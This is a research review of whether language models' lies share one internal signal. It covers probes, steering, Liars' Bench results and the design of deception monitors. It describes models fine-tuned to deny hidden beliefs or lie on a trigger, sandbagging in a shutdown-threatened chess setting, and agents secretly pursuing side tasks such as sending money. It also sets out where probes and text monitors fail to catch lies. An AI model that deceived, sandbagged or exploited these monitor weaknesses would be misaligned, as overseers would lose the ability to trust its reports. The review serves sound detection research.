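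Vicidomini argues that a single direction works less well when the statements are more varied. On a mixture of two collections of facts, the direction along which pairs of true and false statements differed most scored 0.64, while a linear probe trained with labels scored 0.84. But the linear probe also uses only one direction, so the comparison shows that the direction of greatest difference was a poor choice for the mixture, not that the mixture needed more than one direction.

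### From representing truth to telling it

A model with one truth direction for everything it believed could still be dishonest, since a liar also needs to keep track of what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth: it must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong. They give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone could make excellent forecasts by reversing his tips, but those forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them.

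Honesty also requires a link between what the model believes and what it asserts, and none of these probing studies shows that models have one mechanism for this. A model could record all its beliefs along one direction but use different components to assert them, or it could have several truth directions that feed a single mechanism for selecting which belief to express. Berger also found that a model can mislead people without saying anything false.

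Researchers could look for this link by reversing only a model's representation of one fact, such as whether a product is waterproof. An honest model should then tell customers the wrong thing, and a model that was lying by saying the opposite of what it believed should tell them the truth. If the same components carried the change through to answers about products, sums and the model's own abilities, that would be evidence that honest answers share a mechanism. If the answers stayed the same, the researchers would have found a representation of the truth that the model doesn't use when it answers.

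## Whether lie detectors carry over from one kind of lie to another

Researchers who train a detector on some kinds of lie and test it on others report everything from perfect detection to scores far worse than guessing. To interpret these results, we need to know how much the training lies differed from the test lies in each study, and what else differed between the two sets.

### Seven kinds of lie in one benchmark

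Several studies use Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie.

Five of the seven datasets contain lies by ordinary chat models. For the other two, Kretschmar and colleagues fine-tuned models to lie. In Gender-Secret, the model denies knowing the user's gender, and in Soft-Trigger it answers falsely when a trigger appears in the prompt.

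One of the benchmark's detectors is a probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, similar to the one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. The table shows its AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at layer 20, along with Al Zami and colleagues' results from training the same sort of probe at layer 40.

| Dataset | What the model lies about | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, such as whether it is human | 1.00 | 0.97 |
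| Instructed deception | Facts about the world | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Whether it used a forbidden tip | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender-Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Moving the probe to layer 40 greatly improved its ranking of knowledge reports but ruined its ranking of insider trading. A probe's failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the whole model lacks the signal, though neither layer worked well for every kind of lie.

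A high AUROC didn't guarantee that a probe would catch lies in practice either. With the threshold set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, instruction-pair probes were near chance on most datasets. The layer-40 probe caught none of Llama's 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, despite its AUROC of 0.94. The best detector overall was a language model that read the transcripts, but it couldn't detect those lies because a transcript doesn't reveal whether Llama knew the answer.

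In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) varied the training lies as well as the model layer. They added fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three to the usual training data, then tested the probes on four of the benchmark's datasets. At the earlier of two layers, exaggerations worked best for the convincing game, fabrications for harm-pressure choice and omissions for knowledge reports. The full mixture was never the best. If the different lies shared one easily found signal, we would expect the mixture to help a probe find it.

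### The same denial, true or false

Their probes also scored only about 0.14 on knowledge reports in the Mistral model. Moustafa and colleagues inferred that false denials of hazardous knowledge reverse the model's internal representation of a direct fabrication. The wording of the replies could explain this score more simply.

A model that says "I do not know the answer" is lying only if it does know. But in Llama's knowledge reports, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A detector that recognised only denials would therefore have an AUROC of 0.92, and one that scored denials lower than other replies would have an AUROC of 0.08. Al Zami and colleagues found that even random directions could score as high as 0.93 on this dataset. A very high or very low AUROC here is thus weak evidence about how the model represents lying.

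One experiment held the wording fixed by comparing 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence. It tested two directions, both found without labelled lies.

The first is a persona direction. The researchers had the model play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as an archivist. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the honest roles' average from the deceptive roles' average. They also added ten characters to an existing set of roles: four who know something and deny it, three who sincerely don't know, and three who plainly state what they know.

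They found the second direction, a knowledge direction, using 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details. They inserted the same denials of knowing the answer as the model's replies to both sets, so the denials were false only for the questions the model could answer. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

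Over the five main Llama datasets, the persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.78 for the instruction-pair probe at the same layer. It averaged 0.90 on Gemma and 0.76 on Mistral, but only 0.44 on Qwen. On Llama's identically worded denials, however, it scored 0.72, no better than the best random directions, so it may mostly have detected a manner of speaking. Excluding the knowledge reports, a similar direction built from flattering and blunt roles, with no deceptive roles, transferred slightly better than the persona direction (0.94 against 0.92).

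The knowledge direction did better on identically worded denials. It scored 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral, both above the range for random directions, but was only just above that range on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, although that test had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the scores may partly reflect differences in subject. On Llama, the instruction-pair probe did about as well on these denials.

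Even a signal that perfectly detected whether a model knows the answer would catch only some lies. If a model knows the capital of France, the signal should be present whether it answers "Paris" or "Rome". The knowledge direction scored 0.28 on Gemma's instructed lies. Adding it to the persona direction made no clear difference to Llama's average. On eight datasets from a public lie-detection competition, the combination would have ranked 16th of 30 entries. The best entries instead had the suspect model judge its own transcript.

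### Training on half the kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one, they told a chess program that it would be shut down if it played too well. In another, they starred the correct answers in earlier examples, then starred a wrong answer. They counted it as a lie if the model chose that answer and justified it without mentioning the star.

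One study fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as lie detectors instead of using linear probes. The models learned to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied, with half the kinds of lie used for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others. That was barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning, and combining more datasets didn't help.

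Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked fairly well on other forms. A detector trained on denials of ability in an ASCII text task also worked on the chess setting, where the model again pretended to be less able than it was. But detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play, and those trained on other kinds of lies almost never detected sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

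They suggest three explanations:

- **The model may not know why it answered as it did.** The process that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's influence. The model would then be inventing a plausible reason, not hiding the real one, and training it to report a lie would ask for information it doesn't have.
- Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model switches to the user's answer because of how the question was phrased.
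- The context may change what the model believes, especially in role-play. A detector could then learn to recognise the change of context instead of lying.

The researchers had reason to doubt their labels. They first picked out answers that contradicted the model's stated beliefs. GPT-5 then reviewed these cases with access to the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, in which a model favours text presented as its own. GPT-5 agreed with a person on all the sycophancy cases they both labelled but on only 70% of the unfaithful explanations, and each comparison involved ten cases or fewer.

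Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when the researchers simply asked it about them. This suggests that one model can recognise many kinds of lie, but not that it would produce them all in the same way.

### Instructed lies and chosen ones

Luikham compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. For each setting, Luikham subtracted the average activation for honest responses from the average for deceptive ones. The directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, while unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.01.

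A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.92 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect instructed lies too. The noisier labels for spontaneous lies may also have kept the probe from relying on details of the setting.

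The probe that missed most spontaneous fabrications had a harder task, because it had to tell fabrications, omissions and honesty apart. Two-way probes did better, which suggests that the two settings share a signal for deception but differ in how the model represents each type of deception.

Glover's *Caught and Corrected* covers only deception that the model was not instructed to carry out. Glover wrote 48 scenarios in which a model discovers an inconvenient fact, such as a defect in a product it is selling or a mistake of its own, and someone then asks about it. A language model graded about 6,900 responses from three Gemma models and Llama-3.3-70B. Glover subtracted the average activations for honest responses from those for deceptive ones to get a single direction, then tested it on scenarios that were not used to find it.

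The direction's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.97 in the four models. Glover ranked each scenario's deceptive responses only against honest responses to the same scenario, so the direction couldn't score well just by detecting which prompts tended to produce lies. Response length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.58–0.68. These controls are better than most such studies have, but the left-out scenarios came from the same three families as the training scenarios (selling, concealing a failure and avoiding being shut down). The test therefore shows transfer to new situations more than to new kinds of lie.

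In both studies, a probe could also do well by detecting whether the response disclosed the relevant fact, rather than whether it was deceptive. The fact is in the prompt, and an honest answer usually repeats it, while a deceptive one omits or contradicts it. Glover found that the direction was almost identical (cosine of at least 0.98) to one built from scores for concealment alone. To separate deception from non-disclosure, researchers could test the direction on a model that openly declines to reveal a patient's medical record.

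### Transfer across models, languages and exams

*Rift* provides some of the most striking evidence for a common signal by comparing three small models from different families. Their activations have different sizes, so a probe trained on one model can't be applied directly to another. The study therefore describes each activation by its cosine similarity to the same model's activations for 48 neutral prompts. The resulting 48 numbers have comparable meanings across models.

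Probes trained on one family had an average AUROC of 0.93 on the others. When the way of eliciting lies also changed, from a fiction game to a bluffing game or the reverse, the average fell to 0.82. In one Qwen model, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German perfectly.

The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, so the study repeated the tests with padding added to the honest prompts. The results across languages stayed perfect, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87–0.90. But transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, so it is unclear whether the original 0.96 depended on prompt length or the padding itself caused the drop.

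Besides the difference in length, the fiction-game tests had the model lie after instructions to play a game and tell the truth after a plain question. A probe could therefore be recognising the game, in any language, rather than the lie. Changing to a bluffing game makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the prompts for both games ask for something false.

Another experiment in *Rift* had a closer control, in which both prompts described a game, although still only one asked for deception. The model either bluffed an opponent or helped a teammate, and *Rift* measured how much of the variation in its activations fell outside the eight strongest directions. This share was higher for the bluff in all 24 pairs from one model and all 11 from another. Running the cross-family probes on the same pairs would be informative.

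Yoo and Skapars looked for a common signal that ordinary probes might have missed. They trained probes on role-play lies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets. The probes' AUROC was 0.71 on the model's first report about insider trading, 0.87 on its later confirmation and 0.61 on sandbagging.

They then described the role-play activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They searched these components and found sets of 8 to 15 that worked much better. Probes that used only these components, with weights still fitted to role-play, reached 0.93 on the first insider-trading report and 0.83 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on the test datasets.

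But the search used labelled examples from the test datasets to choose the components, so it could have succeeded even if the lies had nothing in common. Suppose that lies shift each of 100 independent components by 0.3 standard deviations, up or down at random, and that the directions in role-play are unrelated to those in sandbagging. A probe trained on role-play would score 0.98 on role-play and about 0.5 on sandbagging. But about half the components would shift in the same direction in both settings by chance, and restricting the probe to just 14 of these would raise its sandbagging score to 0.79.

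Yoo and Skapars also chose components without using the test datasets, which provides better evidence. They showed a language model the role-play examples at each end of every component and asked it how general the contrast seemed. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on the first insider-trading report, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. The role-play probe had apparently missed much of a signal shared by role-play and insider-trading lies, and there is less evidence that sandbagging shares it.

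In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored at least 0.99 on exam questions about school and university subjects for four of the models and 0.91 for the smallest.

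This is weak evidence about lying, as Zolfaghari acknowledges, because a model trained on wrong answers may not know the right ones. The probes may also have detected some effect of the training itself. In a control, probes distinguished two models fine-tuned on different random data unrelated to honesty, with AUROCs of 0.99 or more. The direction for that difference was nearly perpendicular to the one for wrong answers, but this may not mean the probes detected different things, because truth probes with nearly perpendicular directions had transferred almost perfectly.

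The probes scored only 0.52–0.59 on reworded versions of the original questions. Zolfaghari concluded that they depended on the questions' wording. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their success on a completely different exam, so something besides the wording may have changed between the two tests.

### Changing a lie into an honest answer

Luikham also steered the model by subtracting each setting's direction from its activations while it answered prompts from both settings. A language model then scored the responses for deception from 0 to 100.

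| Type of response | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Each direction reduced deception in the other setting. In the toy model, subtracting setting A's full difference from B's average lie gives (0, −4) in Case 1, which returns the shared cause to its honest level. In Case 2 it gives (−2, 2), which leaves the cause of B's lies unchanged. Luikham's results therefore fit a shared cause better than two unrelated ones. The average for spontaneous fabrication was low because the model rarely fabricated unprompted. When it did, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest, while subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86%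 honest and random directions 35%.

Adding the directions gave less consistent results. In honest responses to instructed prompts, the spontaneous direction raised omission from 1 to 81 but fabrication only from 0 to 22. The instructed direction raised both to about 80. Few spontaneous fabrications were available for estimating a direction, so the smaller effect on fabrication may reflect a poor estimate rather than a different mechanism.

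Luikham took the steering directions from the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun its answer. This position worked best for finding steering directions but poorly for detecting spontaneous deception, where probes trained and tested on that kind of deception had an AUROC of only 0.60.

Glover steered models explicitly told to hide the inconvenient fact. Without steering, at most 7% of their responses were honest. Steering raised this to between 77% and 99%, depending on the model. An instruction to answer honestly raised it to at most 11%. In two of the four models, a direction built from scores for falsehood worked better than the overall direction for deception. Steering worked at only 3 to 9 layers, although probes could detect deception at 17 to 60.

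One of Glover's examples suggests that the direction may control how readily the model admits bad news rather than how honest it is. In the prompt, a battery had lost about 40% of its capacity in six months. After steering, the model wrote that the battery "degrades completely" and was "unfixable", and the grader scored this as fully honest. To tell honesty from pessimism, researchers could steer a model that is lying to hide good news, such as one playing a buyer who pretends that a valuable painting is worthless.

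*Rift* reports much less success with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters. Adding the deception direction changed all eight correct answers, but most became incoherent and none became a plausible falsehood. All eight at first seemed to be lies because the study counted any answer without the correct word as one. Subtracting the direction didn't turn any of eight lies into a true answer.

Glover suggests that directions from instructed lies may be less useful for steering because they partly represent obedience to an instruction. But in Luikham's work, directions from instructed lies worked well, often better than those from spontaneous lies. Model size or the type of task may matter more. In Glover's and Luikham's scenarios, the model could be honest by disclosing a fact from the prompt, while in *Rift* it had to recall a fact. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, had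 intermediate success with models that reason in writing, inducing deception that suited the context 40% of the time.

A successful push towards honesty could also mean that honesty, not deception, has the shared mechanism. Adding deception would then be less reliable than removing it, since there would be no single cause of deception to strengthen. This was true of Luikham's spontaneous direction for fabrication, but not of the instructed direction. Al Zami and colleagues found that adding their persona direction reduced disclosure of a hidden fact from 48% to 20%, but the model's answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters.

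### One direction, several or plain uncertainty

Even if lies share a signal, it need not lie along one direction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, compared four possibilities in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters:

1. Deception moves activations along a single direction.
2. It occupies a subspace, meaning that different deceptions are different combinations of several directions.
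3. It forms a cone of positive combinations, as refusal does.
4. The probes detect only the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which might rise when it departs from the truth.

The results gave little support to the last possibility, that the probes were detecting the model's uncertainty about the next token. Researchers measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely. The correlation between entropy and the probes' scores was at most 0.45, so entropy explained no more than about a fifth of the variation in the scores. Removing its influence lowered the probes' AUROC by at most 0.004.

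Probes failed to transfer between domains, and the choice of layer didn't explain the failure. This is a better argument against a universal direction than the one from restricted probes. Kumar rejected a single direction because probes restricted to one dimension scored only 0.61–0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. But ordinary linear probes also read one direction, and they scored at least 0.998 on the original data, so the restricted probes were evidently reading the wrong direction.

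Kumar didn't find a statistically significant subspace for deception within any domain either, and concluded that the signal consists of many features, each too weak to detect on its own. This resembles the example in which a hundred brain regions each carried a little information about fear. A cone is hard to distinguish from other combinations of directions by reading activations alone. Steering would be a better test, because every positive combination of the cone's directions should produce deception.

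In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Socha and colleagues (2025) used repeated erasure to count directions for deception, as Ying and colleagues did for truth. They found about 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. As with truth, many of these directions could reflect a single noisy signal.

### Four explanations for failed transfer

Putting the detection results together makes it easier to see what changed between training and testing.

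| Study | What changed | AUROC after the change | What else might explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rift* | Language, model family or format | 0.82–1.00 | Different prompts for lies and truths |
| Luikham | Instructed or spontaneous lies | 0.92–1.00 | Disclosure of a fact in the prompt |
| Glover | Scenario, within three families | 0.84–0.97 | The same |
| Zolfaghari | Exam | 0.91–1.00 | Traces of fine-tuning |
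| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play to insider trading or sandbagging | 0.61–0.87 | A poor choice of components |
| Al Zami and colleagues, persona direction | Role-play to several kinds of lie | 0.44–0.90, by model | Manner of speaking |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Kind of lie | 0.70–0.75 | Labels and surface cues |

Detectors generally did best when the subject, language or scenario changed but the way of lying stayed much the same. The persona direction is a partial exception, because it did well on varied lies in Llama and Gemma. This pattern fits the hypothesis that models share mechanisms between behaviours that require the same computation. It also fits four different explanations for why a detector fails on a new kind of lie.

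The explanation based on **surface cues** has the most direct support. Wording explains much of what happened with denials of knowledge, and Hopkins and colleagues found that superficial similarity predicted transfer. The performance of Kumar's probes collapsed when the style of the text changed, even though the task stayed the same. If this explanation is right, a detector should improve when researchers match the wording of lies and honest answers in its training data.

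**Different kinds of lie may share a signal that the detector hasn't found.** When Kumar added varied styles to the training data, AUROC on styles the probes hadn't seen recovered to about 0.98. Yoo and Skapars' selection of components also suggests a common signal for insider trading. However, these results cover only new styles and one new kind of lie. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help Hopkins and colleagues or Moustafa and colleagues. A common signal is therefore either hard to find with ordinary training or absent from some of the lies.

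Wrong labels could also make a good detector look bad. If a random quarter of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect detector would score only 0.75, about what Hopkins and colleagues found on new kinds of lie. But their detectors scored 0.95 on familiar kinds, which would be impossible with that many random errors. Any labeling errors must therefore be fewer or predictable from the text. Predictable errors are a bigger problem for transfer. If every change of answer is labeled a lie, for example, a detector can learn that rule and then fail on data labeled by a different one.

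The remaining explanation is that the model produces the lies by separate mechanisms. This is consistent with detectors failing to carry over between sandbagging and other lies, but none of these studies traced the components that produced each kind of lie, so their results don't distinguish this explanation from the other three. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* recommends specialised probes because the types of deception vary so much, but that advice could be sound even if the types differed only on the surface.

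Repeating Luikham's steering experiment on different kinds of lie could help settle whether they share a mechanism. Two kinds of lie would probably share a cause if subtracting a direction for flattery also stopped a model from falsely denying an ability, but left sincere denials with the same wording unchanged. If it stopped only the flattery, and the same was true of directions found at other layers, separate mechanisms would be the better explanation.

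## What each answer means for building a monitor

We don't know whether deception has one readable signal or several, but anyone building a monitor still has to choose a design. They could train one broad probe or several probes that each target one kind of lie. They could also compare a model's answers with separately measured beliefs, or have a second model read the transcript or the written reasoning. The number of signals matters mainly for choosing between one probe and several, because comparing answers with beliefs requires only a reliable measure of belief, and a second model needs only evidence in the text.

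### Rare lies and many detectors

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. In a million answers, it catches 90 of the 100 lies and flags 9,999 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of the answers it flags are lies. Now suppose a monitor uses ten such probes, one for each of ten kinds of lie, and flags an answer when any of them does. If the probes' false alarms are independent, the monitor flags 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of honest answers, and only about one in a thousand of the answers it flags is a lie.

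To bring the combined rate back to 1%, the builders must raise each threshold until each probe flags 0.1% of honest answers. If scores follow normal distributions of equal width, a probe that caught 90% of the lies it targets at the old threshold catches 70% at the new one. The table compares this set of probes with a single pooled probe that flags 1% of honest answers.

| Design | Lies caught if all ten kinds share one signal | Lies caught if the ten signals are unrelated |
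|---|---|---|
| One pooled probe | 90% | 12% |
| Ten targeted probes | 70% | 70% |

When the signals are unrelated, pooling shrinks the gap between lies and honest answers. In Case 2 of the toy model, the gap falls from 3.6 standard deviations to 1.1, but the pooled probe still has an AUROC of 0.79, which would look respectable in a paper.

If there is only one signal, the ten probes all measure the same thing and raise the same false alarms. The builders would notice this when they measured the combined rate on honest answers, and could lower the thresholds again to catch 90% of lies. Wrongly assuming several signals therefore does little harm, while wrongly assuming one could do a lot. But the builders have to list the kinds of lie first. If an eleventh kind had its own unrelated signal, either design would catch about 1% of those lies, no more than its rate of false alarms.

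Even a combined false positive rate of 1% is too high when lies are this rare. For half of the flagged answers to be lies, the 90% probe would need a threshold that only about one in 28,000 honest answers exceeded. At that threshold, it would catch 36% of lies. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate was that low, the builders would need to test about 83,000 honest answers without a false alarm.

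Requiring two detectors to agree misses fewer lies. Suppose a second model reviews every answer the original probe flags, confirming 90% of the lies and wrongly confirming 1% of the honest answers. If the two detectors make independent errors, 81 lies and 100 honest answers out of the million are still flagged, so 45% of the flagged answers are lies. The improvement is smaller if both detectors tend to wrongly flag the same honest answers, such as passages of fiction.

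### Do different lies need different probes?

Natarajan and colleagues make the most developed case for targeted probes. They had a language model write 23 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Sixteen pairs targeted kinds of deception, such as white lies, bluffs and partial truths, and seven were controls for innocent behaviour, such as joking. They trained a probe on each pair and tested the probes on ten datasets of responses from Gemma-2-9B.

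The probe that used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. AUROC rose most for lies about well-known facts told under pressure, from 0.374 to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that organisations should decide which kinds of deception threaten them most and match probes to those, instead of looking for a universal detector.

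Their finding that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance doesn't establish this. It shows that some instructions work much better than others, but the figure could be just as high if one pair of instructions were best for every kind of lie. The average of 0.797 is more relevant, but they picked each winner based on its results on the same dataset. With 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses, picking the best of 16 equally good probes could add about 0.06 by luck if the probes' errors were independent. The real effect was probably smaller, because all the probes scored the same responses. The winners were also fairly stable, since the best probe on one half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

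Natarajan and colleagues ran a fairer test by matching probes to the 16 kinds of deception in advance. They generated a dataset for each kind, and the matching probe beat the original one on 12 of them but was among the top three probes on only eight. Scores from six of the targeted probes had an average correlation of 0.85, and the researchers accept that the probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

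So matching probes to threats can help, but the data don't show that a universal detector is impossible. Each probe learned one direction from one pair of instructions, and nobody trained a probe on all the pairs together. Cooney and colleagues tried Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training data on 31 models. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original data. This suggests that the more varied data isn't a general improvement, but the comparison doesn't test whether a probe works best on the threat it was built for.

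*Telling FIBS* provides better evidence for a broad detector. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 examples from 28 families of falsehood, and some of these probes combined activations from many layers and tokens. They tested the probes on AI agents that had a hidden side task, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger while paying back a user's friends. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

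The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With 1% of innocent steps flagged, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor did. The probes may have had an advantage because text monitors couldn't see the instruction to pursue the side task. But a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that instruction, because steps before the side task began counted as innocent. Honest runs averaged about 31 steps, so if false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per step would trigger at least one in 27% of honest runs.

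The inserted question may help explain why one probe worked so well. An agent that stole money and an agent that leaked a password are both falsely denying their own conduct if they answer "No". Asking the same question might therefore give a monitor a common signal, even if the misdeeds themselves have separate mechanisms. About three quarters of the training examples also ended with a follow-up question, which could explain why variety mattered little. With 39,000 examples, doubling the number of families from 14 to 28 changed AUROC by at most 0.005.

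### Comparing answers with beliefs

Ordinary inconsistency causes false alarms in a belief check. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 98% of the time, 2% of its answers will contradict its measured belief even when it never lies.

Hopkins and colleagues had this problem when they labelled sycophantic lies. Adding a user's opinion to a question sometimes changed the answer at random, towards the opinion or away from it. Labels based only on changes of answer misclassified every random change towards the opinion as sycophancy.

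Wrong answer keys cause errors too. Cooney and colleagues checked a published dataset in which a model appeared to give wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. A second model disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the samples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled as honest, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers.

Measuring what a model believes about itself is even harder. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained it to have, and it falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. A belief check based on self-reports would be much more practical for the Qwen models.

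### What internal access adds to the text

In 2025, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared monitors that read the transcript with and without probe scores, to measure how much access to the model's internals helped. *Telling FIBS* cites their work among studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, but Natarajan and colleagues emphasise the 2025 study's evidence that probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

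Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, a competition held in July 2026, allowed a more direct comparison. Teams built lie detectors for models from three families. In one track, detectors could read the output of the model being tested and ask it questions. In the other, they could also access its internals. The research group EleutherAI, which was in first place for most of the month, reports that 19 teams submitted entries.

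| Entry | AUROC without internal access | AUROC with internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Best organisers' baseline in each track | 0.758 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| SAIN Groningen | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |

Access to the model's internals raised both leading teams' scores by about 0.02. These scores come from the public validation data, and the organisers had not yet announced results on the hidden test data when EleutherAI described the competition.

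EleutherAI's internal-access entry still relied mostly on text. It added the suspect model's own verdict on its transcript, and used a probe only when the transcript involved tools and contained no claims that could be checked. EleutherAI later tested five probes on a wider range of lies, and each one ranked lies below honest answers on at least one dataset. The team suggested using several narrow probes, such as one for terse replies and one for factual errors, to choose the detector for each answer.

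The organisers planned to rank detectors by their average AUROC over all the test datasets, but an average can hide a failure on one of them. The text baseline scored 0.758 overall because it averaged 0.96 on one validation dataset and 0.56, close to chance, on the other. For a monitor, the score on each kind of lie and the catch rate at the threshold it will use matter more than the overall average.

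Text monitors succeed partly because they share knowledge with the model they monitor. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three other models distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge model could answer the question itself was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. That method wouldn't help detect a lie about the monitored model's own hidden goal.

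Text detectors can also learn to recognise a model's writing instead of signs of deception. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found this in detectors for sandbagging, which caught 89% of cases when the test mixed different models but only 2% when all the text came from the same model.

### Models that hold the belief they deny

Cooney and colleagues wanted to test detectors on models that had learned to lie in training, not just in response to a prompt. They trained 13 models to mention a hidden belief or behaviour in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One type believes the user is a woman but says it doesn't know the user's gender. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French,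 for instance, one model used the feminine form of the verb.

On prompted lies, a version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85. On the trained models, this fell to 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. Its AUROC was still 0.75, so part of the drop came from using a threshold set on ordinary chat. A probe that read the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

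When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, without training it to do so, the first probe performed at chance and the second scored 0.85. Training therefore seems to explain the second probe's failure but not the first's.

A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score overstates how well it would do in general, because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed. This problem is hard to avoid because researchers must detect a model's belief by some method before they can prove it is lying, so their tests leave out lies that no available method can confirm.

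*Telling FIBS* later reported much better results on seven of these models and one of its own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, though only 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at maths. The earlier failures were therefore at least partly due to the detectors, not the absence of a signal. But a simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for one of the most powerful probes.

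### Claims about lies nobody has tested

If a monitor catches all of 100 test lies, its builders can be 95% confident that it catches at least 97% of lies drawn in the same way. To test it on new kinds of lie, they would have to leave whole kinds out of training and count how many the monitor handles. If it handled all of 28 left-out kinds, they could be 95% confident that it works on at least about 90% of kinds. To raise that 90% to 95%, they would need 59 kinds without a failure. The figures for kinds hold only if the left-out kinds and future kinds are random samples from the same source, and a list of lies that researchers thought of is unlikely to be a random sample.

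A probe can flag one model's denials in one setting and miss them in another. *Telling FIBS* describes a model trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on a free plan. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% of denials when free-plan users asked about the same goal. The paper suggests that the model may not believe it has the goal with free-plan users.

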